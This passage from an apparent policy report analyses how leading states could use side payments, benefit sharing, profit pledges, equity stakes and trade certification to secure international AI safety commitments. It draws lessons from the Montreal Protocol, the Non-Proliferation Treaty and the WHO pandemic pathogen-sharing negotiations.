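If the leader pays the 5 in advance, the importer can take the money and stop enforcing the rules. That saves it 3 and costs it 2, a net gain of 1. The leader does better to pay every year and stop when inspectors find a violation. The importer then complies if the payment, multiplied by the chance that inspectors catch a violation, is at least 1. Inspectors need to catch violations half the time if the payment is 2 but only 20 per cent of the time if it is 5, so the leader can make up for weak inspection by paying more.

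The importer also has to believe the leader will pay. If the importer has to start enforcing before any money arrives, and expects the leader to pay only half the time, the leader has to promise at least 2. If the importer expects payment less than one time in ten, the leader has to promise more than 10, which is more than the importer's membership is worth.

Kapstein's *Side Payments in World Politics* (2025) argues that side payments have to be credible to work, which requires binding agreements, and these are hard to enforce between states. According to a summary by Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, Kapstein found that both sides are more likely to stick to a deal when the payment imposes little political or economic burden. This favours modest payments for specific tasks over promises to share large profits later.

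Payments also give importers a reason to bluff, for example by claiming an enforcement cost of 3 when it is really 1.5. The leader can limit this by paying for things it can check, such as inspectors' salaries.

### Computing power, model access or money

Wealthy states and companies could share the benefits of AI in several forms. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes between sharing resources that go into AI, access to finished models, and financial proceeds. These differ in whether the giver can withdraw the benefit and what the recipient can do with it.

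| What the giver shares | Can the giver withdraw it? | Main cost to the giver | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing time | Yes | Capacity that customers would pay for | Recipients train dangerous models |
| Chips | No | Scarce hardware | The same, with less oversight |
| Access to a model over the internet | Yes | Running costs and some lost sales | Misuse and distillation |
| A downloadable model | No | Lost sales | Misuse that nobody can stop |
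| Money | Only future instalments | Public spending or shareholders' profits | Recipients can spend it on chips |

Governments could share computing power by subsidising cloud time or by running a common pool, much as European countries share particle accelerators at CERN. The operator could classify customers' work to check that nobody is training a prohibited model. A cloud firm with a 30 per cent margin can supply $100 worth of spare computing for about $70. If paying customers are waiting for that capacity, supplying it costs the firm the full $100 because it loses the sale.

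Countries also need people who can use the computing power. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Training programmes and public datasets would help at little risk. Publishing the leading developers' training methods would help too, but it could not be undone, and well-equipped rivals would benefit most.

Access to models is easier to supply, and a developer can charge less for it in poor countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which over a year came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. A discount costs the developer little if those customers would not have paid the full price, but customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get it. Recipients could also distil the model.

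Money is the most useful form of profit-sharing for the recipient, which can spend it on hospitals or power stations if those matter more than AI. It doesn't spread dangerous capability by itself. But it is politically harder to give, because voters and shareholders can see exactly what it costs them.

### Objections to benefit sharing

Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant, intractable or dangerous, that geopolitics may limit it, and that powerful states may use it to coerce weaker ones.

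If markets spread AI widely anyway, sharing would be redundant and a weaker bargaining tool. In the earlier example, the importing firm's replaced workers could earn 14 elsewhere. If the foreign seller charges 14 a task, an offer to supply the service at its cost of 4 is worth 10 a task to the country. If a free model can do the task for 7, the offer is worth only 3. Offers of computing power should keep their value better, since every model needs chips to run.

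Sharing the profits is hard partly because governments lack the will. Rich countries have long promised to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries spent more than that. Governments would also have to agree on who gets what. A fund of $10 billion, divided equally among 190 states, would give each about $53 million. Divided by population, it would give India about $1.8 billion and Iceland less than half a million dollars. Neither rule would suit a fund meant to buy safety commitments, which would pay most to the states that host data centres or supply chips, and these are often not the poorest.

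The added danger comes from misuse and competition. If shared resources allowed another developer to reach the frontier, the others might race harder, as they do in Gan's model. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with benefits that carry less risk, such as internet connections, tools for defending computer networks or systems that detect epidemics early. Security can also be a reason to share. For example, the United States gives other governments, including China's, satellite-tracking data to prevent collisions in orbit.

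Leading states guard whatever they think gives them an advantage, so geopolitics limits sharing most when AI is most important. A country offered a generous share therefore has reason to doubt that the offer will hold after the next AI breakthrough.

Coercion can produce the same commitment as a payment. Suppose the leader threatens to cut off trade worth 6 to the importer unless it joins. The importer joins, because losing 1 is better than losing 6. The leader gets its 10 and pays nothing. The total gain is still 9, but the importer is worse off than before the threat. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could impose new controls just to offer to lift them, or let a country come to depend on its models and then make demands.

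Safety conditions can feel coercive even when the giver means well, because they let foreigners monitor how a country uses its own computers. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models also shows that recipients can lose access without breaking any rule.

### Pledges to give away a windfall

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. An AI company would promise, before it became very rich, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. In their example, it would give away 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and half of anything higher.

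World output is about $120 trillion, so the first threshold is about $120 billion. Nvidia's operating profit of $130 billion is just above it, so the company would owe about $100 million. A company with profits of 2 per cent of world output would owe about $250 billion a year, more than all governments' development aid in 2024.

The promise is cheap to make early because the company will probably never have to pay. But it could become very expensive to keep, and Kapstein's findings suggest that promises fail when that happens. OpenAI began with a similar rule, which capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues reported in January 2025 that OpenAI planned to abandon the rule to attract investors. It did so that October, leaving the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares.

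A windfall pledge buys no safety commitments unless someone attaches conditions. If a trust paid every country, those outside a safety agreement would get the same money as its members. Paying only countries with working inspections would give outsiders a reason to join, but only after the profits had arrived, and the agreement would be needed before then.

### Shares in the developers

Nick Bostrom proposed a different approach in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop the most advanced AI under the laws of their home country, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom thinks this is more realistic than a joint international laboratory because it relies on existing companies and property rights.

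Anthropic's public offering in November made part of this possible. A government that buys shares at the market price gains nothing at first, but the shares act as insurance, because they should rise in value if AI profits grow at the expense of its own workers. Dennis and colleagues describe a public version, in which an international body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends.

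Foreign ownership of the leader's AI industry changes the motives of both sides. An importer with a large enough share of the leader's AI income would join a safety agreement without being paid to. But if the safety rules reduced that income, foreign shareholders would have the same reason as American ones to oppose limits.

Foreign ownership makes racing less attractive to the leading state, because less of the profit stays at home. Shares also require less trust than a promise of future payments, because foreign owners already hold them when the profits arrive. The host country could still tax dividends heavily or freeze foreign holdings, as Western governments froze Russian assets in 2022.

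This kind of ownership gives foreign governments little control, because founders can keep a majority of the votes, as at Anthropic, and the US government can block foreign investments on security grounds.

### Certificates and trade barriers

Trade could link benefits to safety rules more directly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license its own developers and large data centres, and the organisation would check that the country's rules met a common minimum and that the country enforced them. Certified countries would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries and would not sell chips to those countries.

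Aviation works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it cannot ground them. The United States can ban a country's airlines if that country fails to meet the agency's standards, so governments have a strong reason to comply.

Poorer countries could ask the AI organisation to inspect firms on their behalf, which would lower their cost of joining. Trager and colleagues also want the organisation, or a separate one, to help spread safe AI technology, so their plan combines a threat with a benefit.

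Punishing outsiders normally costs the country that does it, so each government hopes others will do it instead. Trager and colleagues would make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Suppose a member earns 30 a year from AI trade with other members and could earn 12 from trade with outsiders. It would enforce the restrictions, because breaking them would gain it 12 but lose it 30.

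The same rule could make the system collapse. If a large market worth 10 to that member left the organisation, trade inside would be worth 20 and trade outside 22. The member would then leave too, and its departure could push out others. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few key markets might start such a cascade. The United States and China are the obvious examples of such markets, so the scheme depends on the bargain between these two leaders.

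Evidence from existing treaties favours sharing profits in exchange for safety commitments. A study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022), cited by both Scholefield and colleagues and Trager and colleagues, found that treaties are more likely to achieve their aims if they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement.

But AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. Customs officers cannot tell which model helped design a car, and anyone can download a published model. Restrictions on chips would be easier to enforce. The plan also leaves out military AI, so a government could move a dangerous project into its armed forces.

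### What Washington and Beijing offer now

The closest the United States has come to trading access for commitments was a rule the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It limited chip exports to most countries but allowed more to governments that signed security agreements. The conditions were about protecting chips and models from theft and keeping them away from China, not about limiting dangerous AI. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

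In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete sets of chips, data systems, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government helps finance the packages it selects. The companies must follow American export controls and include measures to keep the systems secure. The order does not require the buying countries to limit, test or inspect advanced AI.

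Earlier American offers were small. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million of loans and guarantees for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023. A partnership announced in 2024 pledged $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries. That is less than a thousandth of what Nvidia earns in a year.

China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits among its main principles and promises infrastructure, products and services for poorer countries. It also supports testing and risk assessment as general principles, but a country does not have to adopt them to get help.

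So neither government now asks for safety commitments in return for AI. Both want customers and diplomatic support, which they could lose by setting conditions. Wiaterek and Snoeij think the competition to supply AI may matter more than rivalry over foreign aid, because few other countries can supply it. They suggest that countries with large markets, such as India, could use their market size to demand better terms for poorer states.

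The American programme could add safety conditions fairly easily, because chip sellers already have to consider who will use their chips. Under the licences that Trager and colleagues propose, data-centre operators would also report customers who train very large models. A buyer that planned no such training would give up little by agreeing. The conditions would help most in places like Kazakhstan, where large data centres are still being planned.

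### Paying a rival

A leader that pays an ordinary importer can be fairly sure the money will not help a competitor overtake it. China, however, could spend a payment from the United States on chips. Suppose every 10 China received raised its chance of winning the prize of 400 by one percentage point. A payment of 100 would then also reduce the United States' expected winnings by 40.

Sharing technology could be worse than sharing profits, because it can draw a weaker state into the race. If winning is worth 400 and competing costs 30, a state with a 5 per cent chance of winning expects only 20 and stays out. If shared technology raises its chance to 10 per cent, it expects 40 and joins in. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe in which narrowing the gap between rivals can intensify a race in this way.

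A rival could agree to receive its share only after the race. In the race for a prize of 400, both states hold back if the loser gets at least a quarter of it. If the winner gave the money to third countries instead, it would have to give away half for the same effect, because the loser would still get nothing. Paying the rival is therefore cheaper, but governments would find it the hardest payment to defend at home.

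A promise to share the profits is hard to believe, because the winner would owe the money when it had the least to fear from breaking its word. If both states thought there was only a 50% chance that the winner would pay, it would have to promise half the prize instead of a quarter.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between the NATO countries and China and assumes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation would be worth more if countries with and without advanced AI still gained from trading with each other, but Finke is uncertain whether they would. Reputation is therefore a weak guarantee of a payment worth a quarter of the prize.

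Smaller concessions outside AI, such as the tariff cuts that Washington and Beijing are already negotiating, would be easier to trust. A lower tariff on farm products helps a rival's AI programme much less directly than chips or model access do. Each government could also restore the tariff within weeks if inspectors found a violation.

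## What earlier treaties that tied money to restraint show

Governments have offered each other money or technology in return for restraint before. Rich countries paid poorer ones to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and countries with nuclear weapons promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced the bomb. For several years governments have also been negotiating a system in which countries would share samples of dangerous germs and receive vaccines in return.

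### The Montreal Protocol and its fund

In the mid-1980s a few chemical companies in rich countries made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of them. The profits were modest, since CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required them to stop altogether. Developing countries that used few CFCs had ten more years to comply. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their refrigerators.

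China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators, at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. In London in June 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost to developing countries of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

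The fund has since approved $4.5 billion in grants for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Nvidia earns that much operating profit in less than two weeks. By May 1997, China had received the most, almost $150 million, or 26 per cent of the money allocated, according to the US General Accounting Office's *International Environment*. More than 80 per cent of the money went to investment projects, which mostly helped factories convert their production.

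The table shows selected three-year budgets. The figures up to 2026 come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The total includes unspent money from earlier periods and interest.

| Period | New contributions | Total budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | $240m | $240m |
| 1994–1996 | $455m | $510m |
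| 2009–2011 | $400m | $490m |
| 2024–2026 | $526m | $965m |
| 2027–2029 | $360m | $695m |

Members agreed the latest budget in Kigali in November 2026 after negotiating into the early hours, the treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported. The new contributions are the smallest since the fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation. The panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). Many delegates said the agreed sum would not meet those needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

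The treaty's members have nonetheless phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In Kigali in 2016 they also agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023, and almost all members met their first targets, according to the Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### Payments, trade limits or cheap substitutes

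*Countries Agree on a Nearly Billion-Dollar HFC Phasedown Fund*, by the American environmental group NRDC, calls the fund a primary reason for the treaty's success. The timing supports this for China and India, which joined only after the fund existed, even though the trade limits had been in the treaty since 1987.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett gives more weight to the trade limits. He argues that they made joining more attractive as membership grew, because each new member closed one more market to outsiders. Fear of losing export markets was probably an important reason that South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, joined in 1992.

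The two explanations are compatible. Suppose switching away from CFCs would cost a country $6 million, and staying out of the treaty would cost it $2 million in lost exports. Neither the trade limits nor a payment of $5 million would persuade it alone, but together they are worth $7 million, so it joins. A country that would lose $8 million in exports would join without any payment. China and India had large home markets, so they were probably closer to the first case.

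Others think countries cut CFCs because doing so cost them little. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts required by the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the long-run benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had already cut their emissions between 1986 and 1989 by more than the original treaty required. They concluded that the treaty largely formalized cuts that governments were willing to make anyway.

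Substitutes made CFC cuts cheaper than companies had expected. Some electronics firms saved money when they found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs. DuPont had patents and research on replacement chemicals, but these chemicals cost more than CFCs, so it could sell them only if governments restricted CFCs. European negotiators suspected that Washington wanted limits partly to give DuPont the new market.

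Low costs explain why the United States acted, but not why China and India joined, since they had fewer skin cancer deaths to avoid and less money to spend on replacements. The payments probably mattered most to them, and the trade limits probably mattered most to smaller exporters.

A limit on AI would be harder for producers to accept than the limit on CFCs was. CFC producers could sell substitutes that kept refrigerators cold, but a developer that stops training larger models has no equivalent product to sell instead. Some safety measures could be profitable, as DuPont's replacements were, because companies that sell testing tools or secure data centres would gain from rules that require them.

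Scientists can also check the ozone treaty by measuring the air, which would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. The treaty still has gaps, because countries report lower emissions of the gas HFC-23 than scientists observe. At the Kigali meeting, members could not agree on arrangements for more monitoring stations.

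### The nuclear bargain

In the 1960s only a few countries could build reactors or enrich uranium, and the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium for reactors outside the Soviet bloc. Companies in these countries earned money from the technology, but its larger benefit was military power.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. It asked every country that had not tested a nuclear weapon by 1967 to give up the bomb for good and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear materials. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

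In return, Article IV recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. It also committed members that were able to help other countries, especially developing ones, to do so. It set no amount or deadline for this help. The agency's technical cooperation programme, which pays for training, equipment and expert visits, runs on voluntary contributions of roughly €90 million a year. Article V promised access to nuclear explosions for engineering work such as digging canals, at a low price that excluded research costs. The explosions proved impractical, and no country ever received one under the article.

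In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### Did nuclear aid reward restraint?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether civilian nuclear help spread nuclear weapons, using more than 2,000 cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. After accounting for other influences, such as threats from rivals, he found that countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk.

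India is the best-known example. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow separated the International Atomic Energy Agency's aid projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, such as uranium processing, from its other projects. They found that countries that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to pursue weapons. Many of the agency's projects concern medicine, farming or water, so the giver can avoid much of this danger by choosing projects carefully.

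Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring. Miller compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes between 1954 and 2000, and found that those with programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. A programme gives a country skills that are useful for building weapons, but it also attracts foreign attention and makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions, because suppliers can withhold fuel and parts.

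The studies differ partly because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which never led to a power station, while Miller looked at energy programmes. All of them rely on few cases, since only about 30 countries have ever seriously explored building a bomb. A government that already wants a weapon may seek civilian help for that reason, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is.

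Even so, the treaty has not been a failure. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for each country's estimated interest in them. The adjustment was needed because uninterested countries are more willing to join.

Civilian aid was a weak reward for this restraint, because countries could get it without joining the treaty. Fuhrmann's other work shows that suppliers used nuclear cooperation largely to strengthen their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Pakistan receives help from the agency although it never signed. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, exempted India from its ban on sales to countries without full inspections.

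Military protection probably mattered more. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a plant from France that could extract plutonium for bombs. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civilian reactors and to reconsider their security relationship, and South Korea dropped the plan. Civilian technology helped in that case because Washington could threaten to withhold it.

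### Nuclear rules as a model for chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar bargain for AI. Countries would need certified safety rules to import the most advanced chips, as in the scheme of Trager and colleagues. Such a rule should be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls, because fewer companies make the goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of goods with both civilian and military uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

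Belfield would also give the AI agency two jobs, promoting access and checking compliance, as the nuclear agency has. The nuclear studies give reason to worry about promoting access, and computing power is even easier to divert than a reactor, since the same chips can run a hospital's records system or a cyberattack. The lower-risk benefits that Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing first, such as epidemic warnings, resemble the nuclear agency's farming projects. Cloud access resembles American support for South Korea's reactors, because the supplier can stop it.

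The nuclear treaty also offers little guidance on how leading states could restrain each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on its terms in 1967 because both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while they kept building their own. An AI version could stop importers from training dangerous models without ending the race between the United States and China.

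### Vaccines for germs

Vaccine makers need the genetic sequence of a new virus or samples of it, and the countries where a disease first appears often have these first. During the Covid-19 pandemic, poorer countries shared such data quickly but got vaccines late. South African and Botswanan scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and many governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while Pfizer's Covid vaccine had brought in about $37 billion of sales over the year.

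The World Health Organization's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but left its most disputed part, the system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex that they would negotiate later. Under that system, countries would quickly share pathogen samples and genetic sequences. During a pandemic, manufacturers would donate at least 10 per cent of their vaccines, medicines and tests, and reserve another 10 per cent for the organisation at cost. Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of Covid vaccine in 2021, so the same shares would have set aside about 2.2 billion doses, enough to give two each to 1.1 billion people.

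None of this is in force. Cullinan (2026) explains in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* that the agreement cannot open for ratification until governments finish the annex. In December 2025 more than 80 developing countries proposed standard contracts that would make benefits enforceable before anyone got access to a sample. They also want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their products to other makers.

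The European Union's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called this a "transactional approach" unsuited to good results. The delegate from Indonesia, which had withheld bird flu samples in 2007, replied on behalf of 33 countries: "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

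In May 2026 governments gave themselves another year to negotiate the pathogen-sharing annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two models that were under discussion by July. The African countries want to keep control of samples and raw data in national and regional institutions, and to bind users early. The EU wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Both models include binding contracts, so the dispute is mostly about where the data is held and when obligations begin.

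A country loses its leverage once it has shared a pathogen's genetic sequence. A company that has already developed a vaccine from freely available data can refuse a request for 10 per cent of its output. A contract signed before the data is shared prevents this, but it would also bind a university laboratory that will never sell anything. The EU argues that blanket contracts could slow research and push users to go around the system. Fearon's model would predict a long wait for agreement here, because both sides expect to be bound by the terms for decades.

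The September round ended without consensus, though delegates said positions had moved closer (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks as the next round opened in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That round also ended without a finished text. Governments now aim to complete the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

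The United States, home to Pfizer and Moderna, left the World Health Organization in January 2026. It has instead asked individual African governments to share samples and data as part of health aid deals. A country that agrees weakens the group's threat to withhold samples.

### What data suppliers can learn from the pandemic talks

AI's data suppliers are in a similar position, because a few companies turn what they provide into a profitable product. The developing countries' joint proposal for standard contracts follows the same logic as the earlier example of the three news archives, which got far more by negotiating as a group.

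Countries that have samples of a new virus are in a stronger position than most data suppliers, because a company cannot make a vaccine without the virus's sequence, while an AI developer can train a model without any particular newspaper. But more countries have samples as the disease spreads, so the first country's advantage may last only weeks. This problem is worse for authors, because developers have already copied much of their work.

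The countries in the pandemic talks are also withholding a safety measure, since sharing samples helps every country detect a pandemic. The delay therefore also hurts people outside the talks. Data suppliers in AI mostly control material that makes models better rather than safer. A closer parallel would be governments refusing to share reports of AI accidents until the leading states offered them cheap access to models. Those reports would be useful, but developers and the leading states could collect many of their own, so the threat would be weaker than Indonesia's was in 2007.

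### The treaties that do not exist

The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are a biased sample, because governments tend to sign agreements they expect to be able to keep. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that high compliance may only show that a treaty required little. Judging whether payments work also means looking at cases where governments could not agree on a payment.

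In the 1970s developing countries asked for an international code on technology transfer that would limit the conditions companies could attach when they licensed their inventions. A United Nations conference held six sessions between 1978 and 1985 but never adopted a code. Developing countries wanted binding rules, while industrial countries preferred voluntary guidelines and did not want to restrict their companies' contracts. The OECD tax deal, which would have moved some taxing rights to customers' countries, also stalled over who should get the money.

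Neither negotiation offered the rich countries any restraint in return, so both were harder to conclude than a deal that would also make those countries safer. But the two negotiations suggest that governments resist a general claim on their companies' profits much more than a payment for a specific task, such as converting a refrigerator factory.

### The three cases compared

| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Pandemic Agreement |
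|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the profits | A few chemical companies in rich countries | A few states with reactors and enrichment plants | A few vaccine makers |
| What the treaty asks for | An end to ozone-depleting chemicals | No new nuclear-armed states, and inspections | Fast sharing of samples and sequences |
| What it offers | Extra costs of switching, $4.5bn so far | Civilian nuclear help, with no fixed amount | 10% of products free and 10% at cost |
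| Result by late 2026 | 99.5% phased out | Nine nuclear-armed states | Not in force, annex unfinished |
| Main difference for AI | Substitutes existed, and scientists could measure emissions | The leading states kept their weapons | Samples are harder to replace than most training data |
| View it supports most | Concentration makes agreement easier | Security outweighs profit | Others lack a reason to join |

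The ozone treaty supports the view that concentration makes agreement easier, because a few governments could regulate most of the producers and the United States gained enough to act alone. It also gives some support to the view that other countries lack a reason to join, since China and India stayed out until funding was available. But it shows that leading countries can cheaply give others a reason to join if they pay for costs that both sides can estimate.

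The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the view that security matters more than profit. Alliances and threats seem to have done more than civilian aid to keep countries from building weapons, and suppliers gave the aid mostly to friendly countries. The treaty's origins also support the view that concentration helps cooperation, since the United States and the Soviet Union, rivals with a common interest, wrote most of it.

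The pandemic talks are the best evidence that an unequal division of profits keeps other countries out of agreements. The supplier countries adopted the main agreement but will not complete it without enforceable benefits. But these countries, like Indonesia with its bird flu samples, control something others need, and most AI importers do not.

None of the three treaties is a good test of the view that a large prize drives leaders to race. DuPont could expect to profit from the ozone treaty's limits, so its commercial incentive favored restraint. The nuclear powers did race, building tens of thousands of warheads after they signed the nuclear treaty, but commercial profit had little to do with it.
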